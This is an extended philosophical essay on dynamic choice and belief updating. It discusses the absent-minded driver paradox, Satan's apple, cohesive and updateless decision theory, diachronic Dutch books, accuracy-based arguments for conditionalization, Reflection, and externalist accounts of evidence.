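Suppose first that she has no way to randomize, so her best plan is to continue at every exit. When she comes to an exit, she has credence 1/2 that it is the first, since her plan takes her past both. Exiting now has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, while continuing gives her 1, so she wants to exit. Yet her preferences have not changed since she was in the bar, and she was already certain then that she would reach an exit. Being disposed to exit would also give her a reason to continue, because a driver who exits whenever she can never reaches the second exit, so she must now be at the first.

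The conflict persists if she can randomize. On the best plan she always reaches the first exit and reaches the second on two trips out of three, so 3/5 of her arrivals over many trips are at the first. Suppose that this is her credence and that she reconsiders the plan, choosing a new probability r of continuing both now and at any later exit. The expected utility of the new plan is

0.6 × (4r − 3r²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3r),

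which is highest when r is 1/3. By this method, the only plan she would not revise is to continue with probability 4/9, which is worth about 1.19 in advance, less than the 4/3 she could have had.

In an ordinary tree, each act contributes to one term of the plan's expected utility. The driver in effect makes a single choice, but she carries it out twice on the way to the motel, so p² appears in the formula. Piccione and Rubinstein add that Savage's states of the world don't depend on what the agent does, whereas whether the driver is at the second exit depends on what she did at the first.

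The best-known reply comes from Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, who deny that there is any inconsistency. As Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) report in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, their main point is that a driver at one exit can determine only what she does there. She should treat her behaviour at the other exit as fixed, while recognizing that she reasons the same way at both. Suppose she continues with probability p at the other exit. Her credence that she is now at the first one is then 1/(1 + p), and her two acts have these expected utilities:

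| Act at this exit | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Exit | 4p / (1 + p) |
| Continue | (4 − 2p) / (1 + p) |

She prefers to exit if p is above 2/3 and to continue if it is below. At exactly 2/3 both acts are worth 1.6, so she has no reason to depart from the plan she made in the bar. On this view, the earlier calculation was wrong because it assumed she could choose r for both exits at once.

The reply works only if the driver's credence that she is at the first exit is 3/5. Piccione and Rubinstein also consider a rule that divides the probability of each complete trip equally among the exits she reaches on it. On the best plan, she leaves at the first exit with probability 1/3 and passes it with probability 2/3, so this rule gives her credence 1/3 + (1/2)(2/3) = 2/3 that she is at the first. Continuing would then be worth 5/3 and exiting 4/3, so she would abandon the plan.

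They show, however, that a bookmaker could exploit someone who uses this second rule. Suppose that the driver always continues and that a fair coin determines whether she passes one exit or two. At every exit the bookmaker offers her a bet that wins $1.10 if there is one exit and loses $1 if there are two. The second rule gives her credence 1/2 in each possibility, so she accepts every time. She then either wins $1.10 once or loses $1 twice, an average loss of 45 cents. If she instead weighted each possibility by its number of arrivals, her credence that there is only one exit would be 1/3, and she would refuse.

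Aumann and colleagues' method doesn't help a driver who can't randomize. If she plans always to continue, p is 1, and exiting is still worth 2 while continuing is worth 1. Piccione and Rubinstein think the paradox is strongest in this version, since an agent may not have a randomizing device. They also question why she should treat a change of mind as a one-time deviation when she expects to reason from identical circumstances at the next exit. If she instead expects to repeat whatever she decides now, she is again choosing r.

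Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, would avoid the problem by never letting the same unlabelled choice occur twice on one path. The driver becomes two agents, each equally likely to act first and each taking the other's behaviour as given. In their only symmetric equilibrium, each continues with probability 2/3. They also have an equilibrium in which one exits and the other continues, with an expected payoff of 2. No single driver could achieve this, so Gilboa's game is not quite the problem she faces. Aumann and colleagues have the better account of the driver who can randomize, because they keep her problem intact and show that her best plan remains optimal given a reasonable credence, although she is indifferent between exiting and continuing when she carries it out.

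### When there is no last choice

The third kind of case involves no uncertainty about the world. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, imagine that Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes in a finite time. If she takes infinitely many, she will be expelled from the Garden of Eden. In Meacham's version, the first piece is worth 1/2 to her, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, and expulsion is worth −10.

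Eve does better to take the first piece, whatever she does about the others. It adds 1/2 to her utility and can't turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite one. The same reasoning applies to every later piece. If she is sure that her present choice won't influence the others, she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. Refusing every piece would have given her 0, and stopping after the first million would have given her almost 1.

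This can't happen with finitely many pieces. Some combination would then be best, and if adding a piece improved every combination that lacked it, the best combination would include it. Eve has no best combination, because she can improve any finite one by adding another piece. She also can't fold back the tree, since there is no last offer to start from.

Planning to stop after a million pieces doesn't help Eve unless she can bind herself, because she will prefer to take the next piece when Satan offers it. Her commitment would also have to be extremely secure. If she still had an independent one-in-ten-million chance of giving in at each offer after the millionth piece, she would take infinitely many pieces with probability 1.

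Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Eve is rationally required to take every piece if she can't bind herself and her choices don't influence one another. To make this easier to accept, they replace her with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece. The thirty-seventh adviser can't affect the others, so her best advice is to take piece 37. Arntzenius and colleagues think Eve suffers because she can't bind herself, not because she is irrational. They deny that a sequence of choices can be irrational when each choice in it is rational. Bartha, Barker and Hájek, in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, find this kind of case more troubling, because an agent with no obvious defect in her preferences becomes vulnerable to a money pump.

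Meacham objects that the ability to bind oneself changes the decision problem by adding options. A theory that leads Eve to disaster in the original problem isn't excused because she would do well in the new one. Omniscience would also save agents from many bad results, but a theory still has to give sensible advice to people who aren't omniscient. The excuse would be acceptable if no rule could save an agent who can't bind herself, but Meacham describes a rule that does.

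### Choosing by the prior's best policy

Meacham calls it cohesive decision theory. A strategy, in this theory, assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face, where a problem consists of her credences, her utilities and her available acts at the time. She evaluates a strategy S by her initial credences C₀ and initial utilities u₀:

Σ (over all w) C₀(w : S) × u₀(w).

Here w ranges over complete ways the world might be. On the evidential version, C₀(w : S) is her initial credence in w given that she follows S. On the causal version, it is her initial credence that following S would bring w about. She then performs whatever act the best strategy assigns to her present problem.

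Such an agent still uses her evidence. The patient from the medical example would still refuse treatment after a negative result, because doing so is part of the best strategy. Her evidence determines which part of the strategy applies, but not which strategy she considers best. The absent-minded driver continues with probability 2/3 and doesn't need a credence about which exit she has reached. Eve has no best strategy, but Meacham lets her follow any that comes close enough to the upper limit of 1, so she may stop after some large number of pieces.

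Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed on the internet forum LessWrong, applies a similar idea to an agent who thinks of herself as an algorithm. She asks which output would have been best according to her prior, counting everything that depends on it, including a predictor's calculation of what she will do. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal and evidential decision theorists refuse to pay after tails in Nesov's problem, while an updateless agent pays because her decision also affects what happens after heads.

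Resolute agents, as McClennen describes them, carry out a plan they have actually made. Meacham's cohesive decision theory requires no previous plan, foresight or willpower. In the counterfactual mugging, the agent hears of the offer too late to have resolved anything, but a cohesive agent still pays because she would have bound herself to pay if she had been able to. If Eve has resolved to stop after a million pieces, McClennen's approach requires her to stop there, whereas cohesive decision theory only permits it.

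It is unclear which credences should count as initial. Meacham finds it arbitrary to use the first credences a person ever had, and prefers those she ought to have if she had no evidence. Another option is the initial credences of an ideal person in her situation. These choices can lead to different acts. Readers of Nesov's post imagined a second predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If the agent's prior gives probability p to meeting No-mega and 1 − p to meeting Omega, the strategy of paying Omega is worth $4,950(1 − p) and the strategy of refusing is worth $10,000p. Paying is better only if p is below 99/299, or about 0.33. An agent whose prior treats the two predictors as equally likely should therefore refuse Omega, even after she has met Omega and is certain she will never meet No-mega. Some readers replied that the problem stipulates that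 Omega exists, but an agent who takes that as given has already updated on it.

The theory also gives no guidance about possibilities the agent had never considered. If her prior gives no credence to meeting a predictor, every way of responding to one has the same expected utility in advance. A defender of the theory could instead evaluate strategies by the prior she would have had if she had thought of the possibility. Which strategy is best could then change when she thinks of a new possibility, though never because of evidence alone.

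Meacham acknowledges some counterintuitive results. An alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar should go there, even though she expects to drink, because the best strategy is to go and not drink. The evidential version also has an odd result in Allan Gibbard and William Harper's case, where an agent can take one or both of two transparent boxes. The first holds a million dollars if a nearly infallible predictor expected her to take it alone, and is otherwise empty. The second always holds $1,000. The best strategy is to take only the first box whatever she sees, so in the rare case where the predictor is wrong, she takes an empty box and leaves the $1,000.

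The most natural objection to paying is that an agent who has seen tails knows she can no longer win the $10,000, so she seems to have no reason to give up $100. Meacham replies that requiring her to act on her present credences alone assumes standard decision theory, which is what is in dispute. Meacham thinks we should judge a rule by whether its prescriptions are intuitively correct. But this test gives little support to paying Omega, because intuitions favour refusing at least as strongly as paying. The cases of Eve and the hitchhiker provide better support for choosing by policy, because an agent in either position is certain to end up better off if she follows the best policy.

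One can modify the mugging so that this is true of it too. Suppose that Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and then gives the agent $10,000 if she would also have paid after the other result. An agent who always pays is certain to gain $9,900, and one who always refuses gets nothing. This is a good reason to prefer the policy of paying in the modified problem, but it doesn't follow that she should pay in the original, where she can only lose after tails. Meacham's own criticism of Arntzenius and colleagues applies here, since how well an agent would do in a different problem doesn't determine what she should do in the one she faces.

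## Arguments that one should plan to conditionalize

The dispute over the counterfactual mugging is about how much weight an agent should give to a policy she judged best before she learned more. The same issue arises for beliefs. A patient waiting for a test can plan what credence to have after each result, as well as whether to accept treatment. The two standard arguments for conditionalization are based on comparing such plans, and their conclusion is that the best plan is to conditionalize.

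The earlier betting proof assumed that an agent ought to keep her practical plans, and inferred that she must conditionalize. The standard arguments don't assume this. They show that every plan for what to believe, other than conditionalizing, is faulty even before she learns anything.

Both arguments assume that E₁, …, Eₙ are mutually exclusive and exhaustive, that each has positive prior credence, and that the agent will learn exactly one of them, the true one. Under these assumptions, her evidence entails what her evidence is, but some philosophers deny that evidence always does this. Rescorla, in *On the Proper Formulation of Conditionalization*, adds that people can become certain of something false, and that the usual versions of both arguments don't allow for this.

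### The diachronic Dutch book

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent when a bookmaker offers it, that together guarantee her a loss. As *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) recounts, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used such sets to argue that credences should obey the probability axioms. The philosopher David Lewis extended the method to changes of credence, with bets offered at different times. Lewis wrote the argument out in 1972 as a course handout, thinking it was already well known, and Paul Teller published it in 1973 with full credit. Lewis's own text appeared in 1999 as *Why conditionalize?*

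Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 in E and a conditional credence C(A | E) of 0.6. Her credence is therefore 0.3 that E and A are both true and 0.2 that E is true and A false. She nevertheless plans to have credence 0.5 in A if she learns E. A bookmaker who knows this offers her three trades:

- She pays 0.6 now for a ticket worth 1 if A is true. If E turns out to be false, she returns the ticket and gets her money back.
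- She also makes a side bet now, which pays her 0.05 if E is true and costs her 0.05 if E is false.
- If she learns E, she sells the ticket back for 0.5.

She regards each trade as fair when the bookmaker offers it. The ticket has an expected value of 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0, the side bet is an even bet on something she thinks as likely as not, and 0.5 is what the ticket will be worth to her once she has followed her plan. But she loses 0.05 in every case:

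| | E and A true | E true, A false | E false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket | +0.40 | −0.60 | 0 |
| Selling it back | −0.50 | +0.50 | 0 |
| Side bet | +0.05 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Total | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The same trades guarantee a loss for any plan that departs from conditionalization. Let p be C(A | E) and let q be the lower credence she plans to adopt. Buying the ticket and selling it back costs her p − q if E is true and nothing otherwise. With a fair side bet on E, she loses C(E) × (p − q) whether or not E is true. If q is higher than p, the bookmaker buys the ticket from her first and sells it back later.

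Brian Skyrms proved the converse in 1987. If the agent conditionalizes, no bookmaker who knows only what she knows can make a Dutch book against her. She accepts a bet only if its expected value at the time isn't negative. The expected value of all her bets, calculated in advance, is the expected value of the early ones plus, for each Eₖ, C(Eₖ) times the expected value by C(· | Eₖ) of the bets she would accept after learning Eₖ. None of these terms is negative, so the total isn't either, whereas a guaranteed loss would have a negative expected value. The converse matters because exposure to a sure loss wouldn't count against other plans if conditionalizers were exposed to one too.

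The trades are better understood as a way to expose a conflict in the agent's attitudes than as a practical threat, since few people meet bookmakers like this and she could avoid the loss by refusing to bet. She now values a ticket on A, in case E is true, at 0.6, but she plans to value the same ticket at 0.5 in that case.

### The accuracy argument

One might still doubt that money has much to do with what someone ought to believe. Greaves and Wallace's *Justifying conditionalisation* (2006) instead compares plans by their expected epistemic utility, which most later writers take to be accuracy, or closeness to the truth.

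The most familiar measure of accuracy is the Brier score. It is a penalty equal to the squared distance between a credence and the truth, where truth counts as 1 and falsehood as 0. A credence of 0.6 in A has a penalty of 0.16 if A is true and 0.36 if A is false. For credences in several propositions, one adds up the penalties. If an agent has credence p in A, she expects a credence of q to have the penalty

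p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Only the last term depends on q, and it is zero only when q equals p. So whatever credence she has, she expects every other credence to be less accurate.

A measure with this property is strictly proper. Write Acc(c, w) for the accuracy of credence function c if w is the complete way the world is. The measure is strictly proper if, for every probability function c and every other credence function c*,

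Σ (over all w) c(w) Acc(c, w) > Σ (over all w) c(w) Acc(c*, w).

Some natural measures fail this test. Suppose the penalty were the distance from the truth rather than its square. If an agent had credence 0.6 in A, her expected penalty for credence q would be 0.6(1 − q) + 0.4q = 0.6 − 0.2q. This is lowest when q is 1, so she would expect to become more accurate by making herself certain of A without any evidence.

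With a strictly proper measure, the proof is short. A plan assigns a credence function cₖ to each Eₖ, and its expected accuracy by the agent's prior is

Σₖ Σ (w in Eₖ) C(w) Acc(cₖ, w) = Σₖ C(Eₖ) × [Σ (over all w) C(w | Eₖ) Acc(cₖ, w)].

Each cₖ appears in only one term, so she can choose the best credences for each Eₖ separately, as she chose the best act when folding back a decision tree. The bracketed expression is the expected accuracy of cₖ, calculated with C(· | Eₖ). By strict propriety, it is higher when cₖ is C(· | Eₖ) than for any other choice of cₖ. Because every Eₖ has a positive prior, the plan to conditionalize has a higher expected accuracy than any other plan of this form. In the betting example, planning a credence of 0.5 instead of 0.6 in A raises the expected Brier penalty by 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005.

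P. M. Brown gave a practical version of this argument in 1976, in which an agent chooses an updating rule and then performs whichever act has the highest expected utility by her new credences. As *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) explains, conditionalizing always maximizes her expected utility as calculated beforehand, but other rules may do equally well if they lead to the same acts. For instance, the patient who divides her credence equally after a positive result still accepts the treatment.

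The practical and accuracy versions are closely related. Suppose again that the agent must choose between a ticket worth 1 if A is true and a certain payment of r, where r is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Let p be her credence in A given E, and suppose she plans to act on a credence of q once she learns E. By her current credences, she will choose wrongly whenever r falls between p and q, and each such mistake loses her the difference between p and r. Averaged over r, the loss is (q − p)²/2, half the extra Brier penalty. So an agent who does not know what choices she will face has a reason to minimize the Brier penalty even if she does not value accuracy for its own sake.

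The proof no longer applies if she may become certain of something false. Suppose that when the patient becomes certain that her report reads "positive", she has misread it 2% of the time. A plan to be certain of the result in that situation has an expected Brier penalty of 0.02, while a plan to have credence 0.98 in it has a lower expected penalty of 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196.

The proof also assumes that adopting a credence doesn't affect what is true. If patients recover more often when they are confident of recovering, a patient might maximize her expected accuracy by planning to be certain of recovery whatever her test shows. Carr (2019) thinks that accuracy-based justifications of conditionalization succeed only within a nonconsequentialist theory of epistemic decisions, on which a belief gets no credit for making itself true.

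### Believing all and only truths

The proof compares only plans that assign a single set of credences to each Eₖ. Without this restriction, conditionalizing would do worse than the omniscience plan, which assigns credence 1 to every truth and 0 to every falsehood however the world turns out, and so always has a Brier penalty of zero. The agent cannot follow this plan, just as she cannot follow the rule "treatment if ill, none if healthy".

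Zendejas Medina reports two reasons for excluding the omniscience plan. Greaves and Wallace exclude it because it requires the agent to respond to information that she doesn't have. Kenny Easwaran, who has given a similar argument, requires a plan to give the agent the same credences in two situations if she learns nothing that distinguishes them. If the agent's evidence always settles what her evidence is, both reasons lead to the restriction in the proof. Neither reason is about accuracy, since the omniscience plan is as accurate as a plan could be. The accuracy argument therefore needs a separate premise about which plans an agent can reasonably be asked to carry out.

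### Beating a plan in every case

*An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* (Briggs and Pettigrew, 2018) assesses an agent's prior and her updating plan together, adding the accuracy of her credences before learning to that of her credences afterwards. It shows that if she doesn't plan to conditionalize, some other combination of a prior and a plan is more accurate in every case. This argument is stronger than one from expected accuracy, because a plan with low expected accuracy may still turn out well, so choosing it might seem unwise but not incoherent.

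The agent in the betting example has priors of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 in the three cases, and plans to divide her credence equally between the first two if she learns E. A rival starts with 4/15, 7/30 and 1/2 and conditionalizes, so on learning E she has credence 8/15 in A. If E is false, both become certain of that. These are their total Brier penalties, counting their credences in the three cases before and after learning:

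| | E and A true | E true, A false | E false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 1.280 | 1.480 | 0.380 |
| Rival | 1.278 | 1.478 | 0.376 |

The rival does better whatever happens. Her advantage is tiny, partly because the original agent's plan is close to conditionalization. A weakness of this argument is that it doesn't show whether the original agent's mistake is in her prior or her plan. The rival differs in both, so the original agent could accept the criticism, keep her plan and change her prior to fit it.

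### Reflection

If an agent plans to conditionalize and expects to follow her plan, her present credence in A equals the average of the credences she may have later, weighted by their probabilities:

Σₖ C(Eₖ) × C(A | Eₖ) = Σₖ C(A and Eₖ) = C(A).

For the patient, the expected later credence is 0.41 × 0.659 + 0.59 × 0.051 ≈ 0.3, which matches the current credence. The principle that the two should match is called Reflection. A conditionalizer also satisfies a stronger version: her credence in A, given that her later credence in A will be x, is x. Her credence in A is x conditional on each piece of evidence that would lead her to x, so it is also x conditional on her receiving one of those pieces.

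Bas van Fraassen introduced the stronger version in *Belief and the Will* (1984) and supported it with a diachronic Dutch book argument. It seems strange that people should trust their later opinions this far. Van Fraassen concluded that stating a credence is more like making a promise than reporting a fact about oneself, and that it commits a person to standing behind their future judgement.

Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, no longer relies on Dutch books and instead uses the example of a weather forecaster who, at six in the evening, announces a 50% chance of rain. By the forecaster's own written procedures, every possible set of overnight data would lead to a morning forecast below 20%. One can see that something is wrong with these procedures without placing a bet. Van Fraassen draws from this a weaker principle that also applies to people with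 imprecise credences. Under this principle, one's present opinion must lie within the range of opinions one thinks one may come to have.

A person can satisfy Reflection without conditionalizing. A patient who plans to ignore her test result and keep a credence of 0.3 satisfies even the strong version, although a bookmaker could exploit her plan. Van Fraassen welcomes this, since he doesn't think rationality requires people to conditionalize and wants to know what constrains those who don't.

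There are also cases where people seem right to violate Reflection. Ulysses knows that steering towards the sirens would wreck his ship, and that he will think otherwise once he hears them sing. A dinner guest knows that once she is drunk she will be confident she can drive home. William Talbott gives an example that involves no loss of judgement. Someone who is certain of what she had for breakfast today can foresee that in a year she will have forgotten, and will think it unlikely that she ate that breakfast on this day.

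Van Fraassen replies that opinions formed under hypnosis, or in the worst of these states, aren't really one's own, so Reflection doesn't apply to them. For milder cases, he appeals to integrity. A scientist might discover that a dietary deficiency causes people to believe in materialism, and that her own diet will have that deficiency for the next five years. If asked what she will believe in five years, she should say that, having been warned, she will take care to change her mind only for good reasons. As for breakfast, van Fraassen suggests that a year from now she should have an opinion about how often she used to eat croissants, but none about any particular day.

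Richard Jeffrey proposed instead to restrict Reflection to changes of mind that the agent considers reasonable. This solution is simpler, and it fits the derivation above, which assumed that the agent would conditionalize on something true. The dinner guest doesn't expect to do that, and the person who forgets her breakfast doesn't either, since conditionalizing never lowers a credence of 1. Van Fraassen's answer about breakfast also doesn't help an agent who will have a precise credence about the day in question.

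These cases weaken the Dutch book argument as well. Suppose the dinner guest now has credence 0.1 that she will be fit to drive at ten o'clock, and foresees that her credence will be 0.9 by then. A bookmaker can buy a ticket from her for 0.1 now that pays 1 if she is fit to drive at ten, then sell it back for 0.9 at that time. She is certain to lose 0.8, yet her present opinions are sensible. R. A. Briggs proposed a test to separate misleading Dutch books like this one from those that reveal incoherence, such as Lewis's. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* rejects Briggs's test because its standard for coherence is too strict and it misclassifies some cases of self-doubt.

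But the guest differs from the agent in Lewis's argument in a way that doesn't depend on any such test. The guest only predicts that her credence will be 0.9, and she would prevent it if she could. The agent plans to have credence 0.5 in A on learning E, so she endorses that credence as the right response to E, which conflicts with her current conditional credence. Lewis's argument is therefore a convincing criticism of plans, but not of every foreseeable change of credence.

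### From planning to believing

Suppose an agent ought to plan to conditionalize. She learns E and, without having planned to, adopts a credence of 0.5 in A instead of 0.6. According to *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency*, choosing a new credence function after learning E doesn't by itself expose her to a Dutch book, however she chooses it. The bookmaker's strategy works only against someone who updates by a rule she has fixed in advance. A bookmaker who sold this agent a ticket for 0.6, hoping to buy it back more cheaply, was lucky, since the agent might equally have moved to 0.7.

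David Christensen raises a more general objection in *Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs* (1991). If a wife has credence 0.6 in A and her husband has credence 0.5, a bookmaker can sell her a ticket for 0.6, buy one from him for 0.5, and take 0.1 from the household whatever happens. This doesn't show that either of them is irrational, because spouses needn't agree. Christensen asks why a person's credences at different times should agree either.

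A defender of Lewis can answer that an agent making a plan has both her present conditional credence and her planned credence in mind, whereas the spouses' credences belong to different people. If the couple made a joint plan to buy at 0.6 and sell at 0.5, one could criticize that plan. This is a good defense of the claim about planning, but it gives the agent no reason to follow her plan once she has learned E, and Christensen's comparison still has force there.

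The accuracy framework offers a way to avoid plans altogether. Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew proposed that an agent who has learned E should adopt the credence function c that maximizes

Σ (w in E) C(w) Acc(c, w).

This is her old calculation of expected accuracy without the cases that E rules out. It equals C(E) times the expected accuracy of c by C(· | E), so, by strict propriety, C(· | E) again uniquely maximizes it. A Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supplement, *Proof of Theorem 12*, gives a proof of this kind. Pettigrew later abandoned the argument but took it up again in *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023).

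The argument does establish what she should believe after learning E, but it requires her to weight the remaining cases by C, her earlier credences. If she has since come to doubt those credences, she can reasonably ask why she should still use them to calculate expected accuracy. So this argument, too, gives her earlier attitudes authority over her later ones, even though it isn't about plans.

Some philosophers deny that earlier attitudes ever have such authority. Sarah Moss, in *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action under Indeterminacy* (2015), and Brian Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015), hold that what it is rational for someone to believe now depends only on her present state. Her past credences matter only as evidence, much like someone else's opinions. Hedden supports this view with puzzles about personal identity. Philosophers disagree about whether a traveller survives if a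 machine destroys her and creates a duplicate elsewhere, but the duplicate shouldn't have to settle that question to know how confident to be about the weather.

On this view, conditionalization can still be a good guide. Hedden holds that there is a single rational initial credence function P, and that an agent's credences at every moment should equal P conditional on her total evidence at that moment. If her evidence was K and she then learns E, her credences should change from P(· | K) to P(· | K and E). Conditionalizing on E would produce the same change, but here it follows from two separate requirements, each about a single moment, with no requirement linking them.

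The approaches differ when an agent forgets. Conditionalization requires the person in Talbott's example to remain certain forever of what she ate for breakfast, while Hedden's rule requires her to believe whatever her remaining evidence supports. Hedden's rule is more plausible here, because it would be odd to criticize her for losing a certainty she no longer has any evidence for.

They also differ if more than one initial credence function is rational. Suppose that before the test the patient could reasonably have had a credence of either 0.3 or 0.1 that she was ill. After a positive result, the first leads to a credence of 0.659 and the second to 0.09 / 0.27, or about 0.333. If all that matters is that her credences be reasonable at each moment, she could rationally switch back and forth between 0.659 and 0.333 without learning anything. Hedden avoids this result only by insisting that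 P is unique, which is a strong claim when the patient's only evidence is a few symptoms.

The switching patient seems to be doing something wrong, but we can't identify the mistake by describing her at any single moment. This is a reason to accept some requirement that connects an agent's credences over time. The requirement needn't be as strict as conditionalization was for the person who forgot her breakfast. To rule out the switching, it is enough to require that an agent who planned for a piece of evidence carry out that plan once she has learned the evidence, as long as she still has it.

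## Evidence that does not reveal what it is

An agent can carry out a plan for a piece of evidence only if she can tell that she has it. The patient can, because a positive and a negative result exclude each other and she can read which one she got. The standard arguments for conditionalization assume that learning is always like this, but some philosophers think that it often isn't. Evidence externalists hold that an agent can have evidence that doesn't settle that it is her evidence, and internalists deny this.

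### The deceived perceiver and the unmarked clock

Much of the debate goes back to Timothy Williamson's *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), which holds that a person's evidence is exactly what she knows. Nobody can know a falsehood, so someone under an illusion has less evidence than someone who sees things as they are, even if their experiences feel the same. In an example from Salow's *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, an agent who looks at a red wall in good light learns that it is red, but if she looks at a white wall under a red lamp, she learns only that it looks red. Her evidence in good light rules out the white wall. Her evidence under the lamp doesn't rule out the red one, so she can't tell that she has failed to learn that the wall is red.

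Externalists accept this asymmetry because the alternative seems worse. If people only ever learn how things look, it is hard to see how they could learn by looking that a wall is red or that they have hands. Salow also reports a more general argument from Brian Weatherson. A rational person can be wrong about any ordinary subject, and only truths can be evidence, so she may believe a falsehood and fail to realize that it isn't part of her evidence. This failure would be irrational if her evidence always settled what it didn't include.

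Williamson's other example, which involves no deception, is a clock with a single hand, sixty possible positions and no markings. When the hand points to 53 minutes, an agent who glances at it can reliably judge only that it is somewhere from 52 to 54. Suppose her evidence is the strongest claim she can reliably get right. Her evidence is then "52 to 54" if the hand is at 53, and "53 to 55" if it is at 54. Because each position gives her different evidence, she could tell exactly what her evidence was only if she could tell exactly where the hand was, and her eyesight isn't good enough for that.

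Gallow (2018), in *Updating for Externalists*, sets out the assumptions behind this argument. Suppose the strongest thing the agent learns is that the hand is somewhere from a to b, and that she has also learned that if the hand were at b, her glance would not have ruled out the positions beyond b. If she always had the evidence that she had any evidence she had, she could reason that she has ruled out the positions beyond b, so the hand isn't at b, which is more than she was supposed to have learned. Williamson concludes that people can have evidence without having the evidence that they have it. This goes further than the example of the wall, where the agent only fails to realize what evidence she lacks.

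### Evidence about one's own state

Internalists reply that these descriptions omit part of what the agent learns. Gallow illustrates the reply with a game in which someone hides a ball under one of three cups and a player tries to sneak a look. She doesn't know which cup she will be able to reach, or whether she will manage to look at all. She might learn that the ball isn't under cup 1, or that it isn't under cup 2. Both are true if it is under cup 3, so these two pieces of evidence don't exclude each other. But she can also notice how her own credences have changed. If all she has just become certain of about the cups is that the ball isn't under cup 1, then she hasn't just become certain that it isn't under cup 2. Once this introspective evidence is included, her possible pieces of evidence exclude one another.

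Leaving out introspective evidence has strange results. The player might learn that the ball is under a particular cup, that it isn't under a particular cup, or nothing. With three cups, that makes seven possibilities, and Gallow supposes that she thinks them equally likely. She finds cup 1 empty and conditionalizes only on the ball's not being there. Her credence that she learned this is only 3/14, because most of her remaining credence goes to cases in which she learned something else or nothing. This is absurd for someone who has just looked under cup 1, and Gallow expects most externalists to agree that she has some introspective evidence. They would look for opaque evidence in subtler cases.

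Salow suggests a similar answer for the clock, following Robert Stalnaker. On this account, the agent's evidence depends on her best guess about the hand's position, which may be slightly off, and not on its actual position. The same position can lead to different guesses. She can plausibly tell what her guess is, so she can tell what her evidence is.

Internalists may not be able to answer every case this way. *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy* (Schoenfield 2017) considers someone who is about to turn on the radio and might learn that it is raining in Singapore, but might not learn this even if it is. An internalist could say that she learns only that a reporter says so, but the reporter might say so while she hears only static. The internalist could then say that she learns only about her own experience, but that experience might include a pause before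 the word "Singapore" that she could notice but doesn't. To rule out every such case, she would have to be certain in advance that she will learn only about her own experience and will learn everything about it that she could. Even people who think they can't be wrong about their own experience need not accept that.

### A map from worlds to evidence

Let L be a function that assigns to each complete way the world might be, or world, the strongest proposition the agent learns there. Write LE for the proposition that she learns E, which is true at exactly the worlds to which L assigns E. As Zendejas Medina defines the terms, E is transparent if

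C(E ↔ LE) = 1,

so that she is certain in advance that she will learn E if and only if E is true. Otherwise E is opaque.

Exactly one proposition is the strongest the agent learns, so LE₁, …, LEₙ are always mutually exclusive and exhaustive, but E₁, …, Eₙ may not be. Schoenfield proves that E₁, …, Eₙ are all transparent exactly when the agent regards them as mutually exclusive and exhaustive and is certain that whatever she learns will be true. The standard arguments assume both conditions. The examples below assume that evidence is true but allow different pieces of evidence to overlap.

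Zendejas Medina's main example is about a hand. An agent is about to open her eyes and will either seem to see a hand or not. If she does, the hand may be real, or a demon may be deceiving her. The externalist says that she learns she has a hand if it is real, but learns only that she has the experience if it is an illusion. Suppose her priors are as follows:

| | No experience | Real hand | Illusion |
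|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| What she learns | No experience | Hand | Experience |
| Credence in a hand if she conditionalizes on E | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Credence in a hand if she conditionalizes on LE | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the illusion, conditionalizing on having the experience gives her credence 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 that she has a hand. An externalist would welcome this, since someone in her position should be fairly confident but not certain. She also has credence 0.8 that her evidence is stronger than it is. Her expected Brier penalty for the proposition that she has a hand is 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.064, all of which comes from the illusion.

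The last row of the table gives the results of auto-epistemic conditionalization, under which an agent who learns E conditionalizes on LE. The hand is an illusion in exactly the cases where she learns only that she has the experience, so her credence that there is a hand falls to 0 in those cases. Her expected penalty for the proposition that there is a hand is zero.

The plan does so well because it assigns different credences to two experiences that feel the same. If, as an internalist would say, in both cases she learned only that she had the experience, no plan could depend on whether the hand was real. The best plan would give her credence 0.8 either way, with an expected penalty of 0.4 × 0.2² + 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.08.

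### A foreseeable rise in credence

Gallow's paper contains a simpler example that causes more trouble for externalists. There are four worlds. The agent learns {1, 2, 3} in worlds 1 and 2, and {2, 3, 4} in worlds 3 and 4. The worlds can be pictured as four positions of a pointer on a dial, numbered from left to right. A glance rules out only the far right position when the pointer is in the left half of the dial, and only the far left position when it is in the right half. Suppose the four positions are equally likely.

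Her prior credence that the pointer is in one of the two middle positions, {2, 3}, is 1/2. If she learns {1, 2, 3} and conditionalizes, three equally likely positions remain, two of them in the middle, so her credence rises to 2/3. The same happens if she learns {2, 3, 4}. She can foresee this before she looks, so her expected later credence is 2/3 while her present credence is 1/2, which violates Reflection.

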